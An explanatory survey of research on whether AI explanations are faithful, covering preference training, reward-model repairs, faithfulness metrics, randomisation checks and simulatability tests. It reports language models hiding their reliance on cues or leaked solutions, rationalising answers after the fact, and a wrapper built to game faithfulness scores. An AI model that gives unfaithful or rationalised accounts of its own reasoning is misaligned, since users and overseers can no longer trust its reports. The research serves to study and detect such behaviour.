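Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs used in DPO mark faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the worse response. Safety examples can't be the whole cause, though, because DPO still widened an 8.7-point gap by 11.5 points when the researchers ran the training themselves without any safety data.

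A summary describes a document, not the model's reasons, and a judge who had the document could notice that the summary had reversed it. The researchers came closer to studying self-explanation when they asked models to reason before summarising. When GPT-4o changed a claim, its reasoning most often discussed the summary's structure or style and never mentioned the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often argued that the document was misinformation and then declined to report it. Zahraei and colleagues consider this dangerous because the reasoning seems responsible, but a reader can at least see from it why the summary departs from the document. They had no earlier versions of these two models to test, so they can't say whether preference training caused either pattern.

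Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report encouraging results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For all 18 models they studied, a model's explanation of one answer helped another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. They also tested successive versions of Olmo 3, another open model, and report that faithfulness may increase throughout the training that follows initial training on text, which for Olmo 3 includes DPO.

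Zahraei and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled the gap for a version of the same model, from 5.0 to 11.3 points. This is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' finding, because they mostly asked for predictions about outcomes such as heart disease or income, where the model had no clear incentive to misreport how it reached its answer. Preference training might make explanations more informative in such cases and still make them misleading when an accurate explanation would score lower. Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question how these two situations are related, and neither study repeats Ferreira and colleagues' experiment on a larger model.

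### Telling the reward model what caused the answer

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model some of the missing evidence. For each response, they also run the language model on the prompt without the cue. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the response before scoring it. In the maths setting, the sentence is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." Response A in the tablet example would then lose points for using the solution, just as B does. This method requires extra responses from the language model but no retraining of the reward model.

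They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The broad rule adds it whenever the cue changes the answer. The narrow rule adds it only if the answer is correct or stereotyped with the cue but not without it. The broad rule is easier to use because the developer doesn't need to know the right answer or which answer the cue favours.

With best-of-16 and the larger reward model, the narrow rule lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 93.6% to 87.5%. Accuracy was 78.6% without the solution in the prompt, so the rule removed 41% of the solution's effect. It also removed 71% of the profession's effect on stereotyped answers. The broad rule removed 9% of the solution's effect and 32% of the profession's. The broad rule probably does worse because two samples from a language model can differ by chance. If the model makes one mistake with the solution and a different mistake without it, the broad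 rule adds a confession that may be false.

Adding the confession to every response did little, so the repair must depend on adding it to the right responses. The next table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations when the researchers used the repaired scores for DPO.

| Reward model and rule | Maths, single response | Maths, majority of 16 | Stereotypes, single response | Stereotypes, majority of 16 |
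|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Smaller, no repair | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller, broad rule | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Smaller, narrow rule | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger, no repair | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger, broad rule | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Larger, narrow rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

The repair worked well for stereotypes, where every repaired model gave fewer unfaithful explanations than the model had before training. It helped much less with maths, where even the narrow rule left the majority answers with more unfaithful explanations than before DPO.

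The repair also gives the model little reason to be open about using the cue. The researchers add the confession whether or not the explanation already contains one, so a response that depends on the cue loses points either way. The best way to score well is to stop using the cue. With best-of-16, the narrow rule hardly changed how often explanations mentioned the cue. Ferreira and colleagues mention parallel work by Turpin and colleagues that targets openness more directly by training a model to acknowledge such cues before preference training begins.

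The main obstacle to wider use is that developers must know which cue to remove. The bank could hide the postcode if it already suspected it, but it couldn't hide a factor it had never considered. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a language model to find and remove a list of protected attributes from each prompt, which would still miss anything not on the list. They also tested their maths-trained models on 300 questions about software. The narrow rule reduced reliance on the solutions in three of four comparisons, but the differences were small.

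### Preferences that come from experiments

The repair still relies on the reward model's rating of a response. A developer can avoid such ratings altogether by preferring whichever explanation passes an experimental test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to explain reward models themselves, which normally give a score without reasons.

The explainer is a language model that receives a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher. It lists several features that might account for the difference. Suppose one explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that end with a summary. To test this, the method adds a summary to the lower-scoring response and removes the one from the higher-scoring response, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first change should raise the score and the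 second should lower it. Explanations that pass both tests become the chosen examples in DPO pairs, and an equal number of those that fail at least one become the rejected examples. Human opinion has no effect on the training, even though a person might find "it is more accurate" a more convincing explanation than "it ends with a summary".

He and colleagues trained three explainers for each of three reward models, starting by having them imitate GPT-4o's explanations. At that stage, 25% to 40% of their explanations passed both tests, depending on the explainer and reward model. After DPO, 38% to 48% passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's own. Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers used the same kind of tests in training and evaluation. But the explainers also got better at predicting the reward model's preferences, which the researchers measured separately. Their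 accuracy rose from 61–80% to 82–92%.

More than half of the explanations still failed at least one of the two tests. An explanation that passes both could also be wrong, because a rewrite that adds a summary makes the response longer, and the reward model may be rewarding the added length instead of the summary.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to improve a reward model. They picked out features that seemed unrelated to quality, added them to worse responses, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. They report that this made the model harder to exploit and largely preserved its general ability. The same approach might correct a reward model that overvalues confident or familiar explanations, but it wouldn't let the model detect false ones.

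RewardExplainer explains another model's scores, not its own answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah and Noah Y., 2026) applies a similar idea to self-explanation, using reinforcement learning to reward a model for disclosing the factors that affected its decision. A model that had learned to disclose the influence of randomly inserted words became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of phrases expressing the user's bias, but the transfer was weak, so a developer can't assume that a model trained to disclose one kind of influence will disclose others.

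A model trained to do well on a test of its explanations, rather than to win people's approval, is rewarded for whatever raises its test score. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used DPO to raise a model's scores on several measures of faithfulness. When they read the explanations whose scores had improved most, they found that the reasoning in some had become more consistent with the answer, and in others more condensed. But some of the improvement came from post-hoc rationalisation, where the model justifies an answer instead of showing how it reached it.

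## Measuring faithfulness without asking users

He and colleagues tested each explanation by editing the input and checking whether the reward model's score changed as the explanation implied. Most objective measures of faithfulness work this way, and Yang and colleagues already listed the approach in 2019 among the common ways to test explanations of single decisions. The evaluator compares the model's outputs on the original and edited inputs, so the test doesn't require anyone's opinion of the explanation.

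In the loan example, an evaluator could change the refused applicant's postcode to one that isn't on the model's list, and the model would approve her. If the evaluator changed her income to £30,000 instead, the model would still refuse her. Together, these results would show that the postcode explanation is right and the income explanation is wrong. The test would work even if income and postcode were perfectly correlated in the bank's data, because the evaluator can invent an applicant with a combination of the two that doesn't appear there.

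### Three measures

*Sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness*, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, are by far the most widely used measures according to Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. Both apply to a *rationale*, which here means the set of features that an explanation picks out as important, whether or not a person would have marked them. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output it gave, such as the probability of the class it chose. Let $x^R$ be the input with only the rationale left in, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with the rationale taken out. Then

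$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the rationale alone keeps the model nearly as confident as before. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model loses confidence without the rationale. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.)

*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies to a feature attribution, $\phi$, which gives every feature a number:

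$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The term $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in score that the attribution predicts, and $s(x)-s(x-I)$ is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

These measures can give conflicting results even for a very simple model. Suppose a model scores an input 0.9 if it has features A and B, or features C and D, and 0.1 otherwise. An input with all four features scores 0.9.

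| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A and B are the perfect rationale by sufficiency and A and C a poor one, but comprehensiveness reverses the order. Both results are correct about the model. A and B are enough to produce the high score, but removing them doesn't lower it because C and D are also enough. A and C are not enough, but removing them breaks both pairs. Text often contains this kind of redundancy. In an example from Zhou and Shah, a review calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", and removing any one of the three words would leave it clearly positive.

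Infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator tries. Removing any single feature leaves one pair complete, so the model's score doesn't change, but removing two features lowers it by 0.8 in four of the six possible combinations.

| Attribution for A, B, C, D | Infidelity, one feature out at a time | Infidelity, two out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
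| 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

An attribution that treats every feature as irrelevant would get the best score if the evaluator removed one feature at a time, but the worst score if the evaluator removed two at a time.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that all three measures can conflict at once. They construct a model with four features and three attributions for one of its outputs, and each measure ranks a different attribution first. Adding a feature never lowers the score in their example, so the conflict doesn't depend on an erratic model.

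### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in a common form to find out where they differ. The designer of a measure must choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. For example, sufficiency keeps only the rationale and counts a high score as success, while comprehensiveness removes the rationale and counts a low score as success.

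How a measure combines the results also matters. Suppose removing three features one at a time lowers a model's score by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and an attribution assigns them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The attribution scores a perfect 1 on a measure that correlates the predicted changes with the actual ones. Its infidelity is 0.047, whereas an attribution with the correct values would have an infidelity of 0.

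Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure computes a different quantity exactly, so the measures are not imperfect estimates of a single quantity. They also doubt that researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness. In their view, everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but nobody can check its accuracy before settling what it means. For example, a reader could take the rationale "A and B" to mean that the model needed those features, which is false, or that those features were enough, which is true.

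If they are right, an evaluator should choose a measure based on how people will use the explanation, because no single measure is correct for every use. An applicant who wants to reverse a refusal needs to know which facts the refusal depended on, so comprehensiveness suits her better. An auditor who suspects that a postcode is enough to get people refused, whatever else is in their files, needs a measure of sufficiency.

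However, some of the agreement that Shanklin and colleagues find is due to the common form, which includes only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. None of the eight measures checks whether an explanation matches the model's internal calculation. If some researchers think a faithful explanation must do so, there may be more disagreement about the concept than the comparison suggests.

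### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official commentary requires those reasons to be accurate but doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them, and lenders need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB withdrew its separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the statute and the commentary still apply.

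One example is a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares a refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It switches the factors one by one from the reference's values to the applicant's and records how much each switch raises the model's estimate of risk. Because the effect of a switch can depend on which factors have already been switched, the procedure averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The notice to the applicant then names the factors with the largest averages.

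The reasons given for a decision can depend on which reference applicant is used for comparison. In a hypothetical model, each missed payment adds 0.5 to the risk score, and every 10 percentage points of the credit limit in use add 0.3. An applicant has missed three payments and uses 90% of her limit. Compared with someone who only just qualified, with one missed payment and 60% of the limit in use, her missed payments add 1.0 to her score and her credit use adds 0.9. Compared with an ideal customer, who has missed no payments and uses 10%, her missed payments add 1.5 and her credit use adds 2.4. A notice with room for one reason would list missed payments under the first comparison and credit use under the second.

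Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the standard for approval. The notice explains why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her, and one of its purposes is to show people where they fell short. One of the commentary's two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. The case for a borderline reference is good but not conclusive, since the commentary's other example uses the average of all applicants.

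The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The procedure divides the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

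Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve that problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would then attribute none of the penalty to either factor, even though together they caused it. The rules don't specify whether "principal reasons" means the largest shares of responsibility or the faults most worth correcting. Dividing joint effects suits the first meaning, and testing single changes suits the second.

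### Inputs unlike anything in training

Altering the input can also produce something the model has never learned to handle. A film review with its most important words removed no longer resembles a review, and a loan application with the applicant's age changed to 22 may still list 30 years of employment. If the model then becomes less confident, the cause could be the information that was removed or changed, or it could be that the altered input is unfamiliar.

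Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how much this can distort the scores. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was a complete document, only the words an explanation had highlighted, or only the remaining words, then wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper left the classifier's predictions on complete documents unchanged, but assigned the original prediction full confidence when given only the highlighted words and zero confidence when given only the remaining words.

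On film reviews, with explanations based on attention weights, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's accuracy on complete reviews did not change, and the wrapper left its answers and highlighted words there essentially as they were. Even words highlighted at random scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without it. (The paper prints identical figures for random highlighting on its two main datasets, so one set may be a copying error.)

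The experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on behaviour that has no effect on the model's normal work. It doesn't show that ordinary scores are wrong, because nobody would build such a wrapper by accident. But ordinary training does little to control how a classifier responds to fragments, so the same explanation could score very differently on two classifiers that agree on every complete review.

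Researchers have tried to make the altered inputs and the training data more alike. Hooker and colleagues remove the supposedly important features from the training data as well, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, a 2021 paper by Hase and colleagues, suggests including copies of inputs with random parts hidden when the model is first trained. This is a sensible precaution for a developer, but an auditor who receives a bank's finished model can't change how it was trained.

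Another remedy, EVAL-X, scores rationales with a separate model trained on partly hidden inputs. Its designers wanted to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues report that two simple encoding schemes still get the best possible score.

### Data whose evidence is known

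Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by making the data themselves, so that they know which features carry information about the right answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists several such benchmarks, including images in which the colour of certain parts determines the class and brain scans with artificial lesions.

An evaluator who knows the evidence in the data still has to find out whether the model uses it. If a model relied on a shortcut, as some did with the clothing images, an explanation that matched the known evidence would misdescribe the model. Such a benchmark is therefore most useful when the data allow only one way to get the answer, or when the evaluator has separately checked which way the model uses.

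Haufe and colleagues think the more basic problem is that developers rarely define what a correct explanation would be. In one of their examples, a model must predict $Y$ from two features. The feature $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$, and $X_1=Y-X_2$. The best model adds the features, since $X_1+X_2=Y$. If $Y$ is 5 and $X_2$ is 3, then $X_1$ is 2 and the model correctly predicts 5.

An evaluator who sets $X_2$ to 0 and leaves $X_1$ at 2 gets an output of 2. $X_2$ is important by any measure that removes features, although by itself it contains no information about $Y$. It helps only by cancelling the unwanted part of $X_1$. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a *suppressor*. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model could use age to correct the reading.

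One proposed requirement is that a method should give importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all fail this requirement, and so do the removal-based measures that researchers use to check them.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the question. The model uses $X_2$ in its calculation, so an explanation that left it out would be a less faithful description of what the model does. A developer who deleted $X_2$ because it seemed unimportant would ruin the model. But a doctor who learned that age was important might wrongly conclude that older patients were more likely to have the disease. A regulator who found that a hiring model gave weight to sex couldn't tell whether the model was discriminating or removing the effect of sex from another feature.

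The example also shows that an altered input can mislead without looking strange. Values of 2 and 0 may each be ordinary, but the evaluator's change broke the relationship the model relied on. If $X_2$ had really been 0, $X_1$ would have been 5 and the model would still have output 5.

Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know and state it as a formal requirement before designing a method. Researchers would then test the method with known evidence and, where possible, proofs. By stating the requirement formally, they may also find that the information isn't available. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on recommending changes that would turn a bad outcome into a good one. In general, such recommendations require complete knowledge of the causal relationships behind the data, which researchers can't get from records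 of past cases.

Shanklin and colleagues also decide what an explanation is for before choosing how to measure it, but they assume that a refusal notice should be accurate about the model. Haufe and colleagues doubt that such accuracy is enough for most of what people want from explanations. It may be enough for a refusal notice, since the applicant wants to know why the bank's model rejected her. If she also wants to know how to become less likely to default, she needs facts about the world that the model doesn't contain.

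Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data can't reproduce every feature of a real setting. A method that gives right answers on simple benchmark data may therefore still fail elsewhere. Benchmarks are more useful for finding bad methods, because a method that gives wrong answers on simple data needs fixing.

### Randomising the model

A different check doesn't require knowing the right explanation. The evaluator replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a paper on the heatmaps that highlight the important parts of an image.

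The test is relevant to user satisfaction because a heatmap can look right for reasons unrelated to the model. Haufe and colleagues note that heatmaps often resemble the output of a simple edge-detecting filter. Such a filter would outline a dog, and a viewer might take the outline as proof that the classifier had recognised the dog, even though the filter uses no information about the classifier.

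Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to sparse autoencoders. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers that nobody can read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that has many thousands of units, called latents, and rebuilds this list using only the few that are active. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to a recognisable concept.

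There are too many latents for people to describe by hand, so a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description. To test the description, researchers give a language model the description and passages with some words marked, and ask whether the marks show where the latent is active. They score the answers by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, and users' opinions don't affect the score.

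Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of the random copies scored about as well as descriptions of the trained models. Scores did fall close to chance when the researchers replaced every word with fresh random numbers each time it appeared, so high scores were not guaranteed.

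The descriptions of the random models may well have been accurate. A random network still passes on information about which word is in its input, so a latent might be active whenever the word "contract" appears, and "the word contract" would describe it correctly. The high score then shows that the description fits the latent, but not that the latent reflects anything the model has learned.

To look for the missing difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. If $p_i$ is the share of its activity on word $i$, the spread is the entropy

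$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

A latent active on only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if latents there stood for broader ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, but it showed a difference between the trained and random models that the standard scores did not.

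The result doesn't hold for the smallest models, where descriptions of random copies scored noticeably worse. Two earlier studies, one of single-layer language models and the other of models trained on chess games, also found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues recommend running the comparison routinely instead of assuming either outcome.

Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness, since it shows only that the explanation depends on the model. An explanation that always named the model's least important features would also pass, because it would change when the weights changed.

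### Training an explainer on the measures

Once a measure exists, developers can build explanation methods to score well on it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, a 2022 paper, warns that this can destroy the measure's value, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A score that tracks quality well among existing methods may not do so for new methods designed to raise it, because these may be unlike any that researchers checked it on. This resembles Herman's worry about users' ratings, except that developers are tuning explanations to a formula instead of to users.

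Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained a network to produce explanations that do well on ten measures at once. They ran up to 14 existing explanation methods on each input, discarded near-duplicates, and kept only explanations that met a threshold on all ten measures. The network first learned to imitate these explanations. Its training then shifted towards making the importance it gave to sets of features correlate highly with the effect of removing those sets. Compared with existing methods on 12 tasks involving images, text and tables, DeepFaith had the best average rank on ten and tied for best on the other two.

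The test used new inputs but the same measures that had selected the training examples. The ten measures also provide fewer than ten independent checks, because many of them are similar. Four correlate the importance of sets of features with the effect of removing those sets, and differ mainly in which sets they use. The other six change features in order of importance. Guo and colleagues treat infidelity as a correlation instead of a squared error, so an attribution could be twice as large as it should be without scoring worse.

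An average rank also doesn't show how good the top-ranked explanation is. DeepFaith ranked first on one task with ordinary photographs, but it scored only 0.026 on faithfulness correlation, which means that, by this measure, its importance values had almost no relation to the effects of removing parts of the image. It did much better on some other measures for that task, scoring 0.884 on one, and it reached 0.788 on faithfulness correlation when explaining a model that predicts people's age group.

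Guo and colleagues offer a proof that one ideal explanation would be best on all ten measures, but the proof assumes that this explanation exists. In the model with features A to D, it doesn't. Removing A and C lowers the score but removing A and B doesn't, so the ideal attribution would have to give C a higher number than B. But removing B and D lowers the score and removing C and D doesn't, so it would also have to give B a higher number than C.

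The trained explainer is fast because it no longer queries the model it explains. If a bank retrained its loan model, or replaced the weights with random numbers, the explanations would stay the same until someone retrained the explainer too. A fair randomisation check would therefore have to repeat the explainer's training on the randomised model.

None of this shows that DeepFaith over-optimised its measures, and Zhou and Shah provide some evidence that optimising a measure can be harmless. They asked why anyone should use LIME or SHAP, instead of having a program search for the explanation that scores best, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really represent quality. Their program ranks the words in a sentence from most to least important. At each step, it tries every remaining word in the next place and keeps the 100 best partial rankings. They tested it on a film-review classifier,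 averaging each measure over every number of words kept or removed.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search was bound to do well on these two measures. But Zhou and Shah report that its explanations also did well on average on several other measures and were competitive in tests with known evidence. They found no strong sign that the search was exploiting quirks of the classifier.

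Zhou and Shah's result is compatible with Hsia and colleagues' because Zhou and Shah did not change the classifier and searched only for a better explanation, while Hsia and colleagues kept the explanation and changed how the model responded to fragments. The risk seems greater when training can change the model being explained. For example, Sun and colleagues trained language models on faithfulness measures, and some of the improvement came from rationalisation.

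DeepFaith also does not change the model, which is reassuring, although a network trained on ten measures might find weaknesses that a search on short film reviews did not. A stronger test would score it on data that has known evidence and was not used in its training. Guo and colleagues also note that its highlights fall on meaningful parts of images and on words that express sentiment, but this is evidence that the explanations are plausible rather than faithful.

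### What people still choose

None of the formulas in this section has a term for what a user likes. The income answer doesn't score higher on comprehensiveness for being familiar or encouraging, and the model's responses stay the same even if many applicants share a mistaken belief about lenders. This removes the direct influence of user preferences that Herman worried about.

People still choose what to remove, what to replace it with, how many features an explanation may name and which measure to report. Users' preferences can return through these choices. A bank might try several reference profiles and keep the one whose reasons drew the fewest complaints, and every notice would still score well by the bank's own measure. Haufe and colleagues note that developers in research can similarly make their own method look especially faithful by choosing a measure that suits it.

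Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing these choices and the reasons for them. An outsider could then object to using an ideal customer as the reference, which is hard to do when the bank reports only that its notices are faithful. It would also help if the bank had to commit to its choices before seeing which explanations they favoured.

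## Testing whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers can involve people in the evaluation without relying on their opinions by asking them to predict what the model will do. For example, if the bank tells the refused applicant that her income was too low, a researcher can ask her what the bank would decide if she earned £30,000 and lived at the same address. She would wrongly predict an approval. If the bank had named her postcode as the reason, she would correctly predict another refusal. Her score depends on what she understood, which measures such as comprehensiveness leave out, rather than on which explanation she likes.

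*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well they can do this for altered versions of the explained input. An explanation's score depends heavily on the choice of test cases. The income answer would lead to the right prediction for 940 of the bank's 1,000 past applicants, so it would score well on randomly chosen applicants. The altered application is a harder test because it changes the income but keeps the postcode the same.

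Predicting a model well is also different from making good decisions with its help, as Buçinca and colleagues found with photographs of food.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned counterfactual simulatability into two measures for language models that explain their own answers. A language model first writes altered versions of a question. People then read the original question, answer and explanation, and infer how the model would answer each altered version. Let $C^*$ be the set of altered questions for which the explanation allows a prediction, $h(x')$ the answer a reader infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the answer the model gives. Precision is the share of correct predictions:

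$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x')=o_{x'}\bigr]$$

Generality measures how varied these questions are. If $\alpha$ is the similarity of two questions, then

$$\text{generality}=1-\frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x'\neq x''}\alpha(x',x'').$$

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 answered yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no. Suppose a second altered question is about pepperoni, and GPT-4 answers yes as the reader expects. One of the two predictions is right, so the precision is 0.5.

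One of Chen and colleagues' similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six words, which makes both the similarity and the generality 0.5. A question about cinemas in Casablanca would not count towards either measure, because the explanation gives no basis for predicting the answer.

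GPT-4's explanation was coherent and factually correct, so a reader would probably find it plausible. But it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a closely related question.

An explanation can also lose precision when the reader's background knowledge differs from the model's. A reader who sees the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" would infer that the model will say pigs can use them. If the model wrongly classified pigs as non-omnivores, it could answer no without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation because checking the model's background knowledge on every subject would take too long.

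They describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person must make the predictions. A full list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but a person couldn't use it to predict what the model would do.

### What GPT-4's explanations were worth

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. One was StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The other was to read two replies to a post and choose the one people had preferred. Each model wrote its explanation either before its answer, as a chain of thought, or afterwards.

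On StrategyQA, people's predictions were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% of the time for GPT-4. On the second task, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people, and precision was 85–86% for GPT-3.5 and 92–93% for GPT-4. The model could use explanations written before the answer to reach it, but these were no more precise than explanations written afterwards.

The measure detects bad explanations. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

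People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Among the four explanations of the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks. Different people's ratings correlated at only about 0.38. That much disagreement would weaken a real correlation, but it wouldn't reduce a strong one to 0.02. Chen and colleagues conclude that preference training may not make explanations more precise.

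This is weaker than Herman's claim, which would require more plausible explanations to be less precise. Chen and colleagues did not find that. They also compared explanations that the models already produced, but training could lead a model to write explanations unlike any of these.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to longer answers. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they broke each explanation into separate points and counted how many appeared in the model's next output. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its news summaries, but only 0.51 to 0.59 for those of its medical suggestions. The program that broke up the explanations succeeded with only 57% of the medical ones, so part of the difference could come from the measurement. But when the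 researchers gave the model its own explanation to follow, precision was 1.00, which suggests that the model normally departed from what it had written.

The high score for news is also hard to interpret because one of the explanations was that a summary should include the key event, which most readers would expect without being told.

### When the model does what people expect

Suppose a model does what most people would expect in 80 of 100 test cases. Someone who ignores the explanation and always guesses the expected result will score 80%. Someone who reads an explanation that merely confirms what she already believed will get the same score, however satisfying she finds it. A precision of 80% could therefore mean that the explanation did not improve people's predictions at all.

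The researcher should also test people without an explanation and report the gain. But two explanations with the same gain can still be very different:

| Explanation | Expected cases right (of 80) | Unexpected cases right (of 20) | Total right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 80 | |
| A | 80 | 6 | 86 | 6 |
| B | 72 | 14 | 86 | 6 |

Explanation B shows people most of the cases where they were wrong about the model, but it also misleads them about eight ordinary cases. An auditor looking for surprising behaviour would learn more from B, but she could only tell this if the researcher scored the 20 unexpected cases separately.

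*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, by González, Rogers and Søgaard, showed that this problem can change which explanation method performs best. Participants read a question and a Wikipedia passage, then chose the words they thought a model would give as its answer. One model usually answered correctly. The other had learned to take the last word of the question and select its first occurrence in the passage, a rule nobody would expect. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded".

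Some participants saw the passage with ten words highlighted. These were the words that had most influenced the model, as measured by either plain gradients or *integrated gradients*, which combine many gradients calculated between a neutral input and the real one. The table shows how often people predicted the model's answer.

| Highlighting | Usually correct model | Model with the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
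| None | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |

A researcher who tested only the usually correct model would choose integrated gradients. When the model followed the odd rule, where people's expectations didn't help, plain gradients did 11 points better. Participants without highlighting saw the odd model's real answer after every question and still didn't work out the rule. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer.

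The highlighted words came from the same passage as the answer, so people may have found the answer among them without understanding the rule. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that expectations affect the comparison between methods than it is of what people learned about the model.

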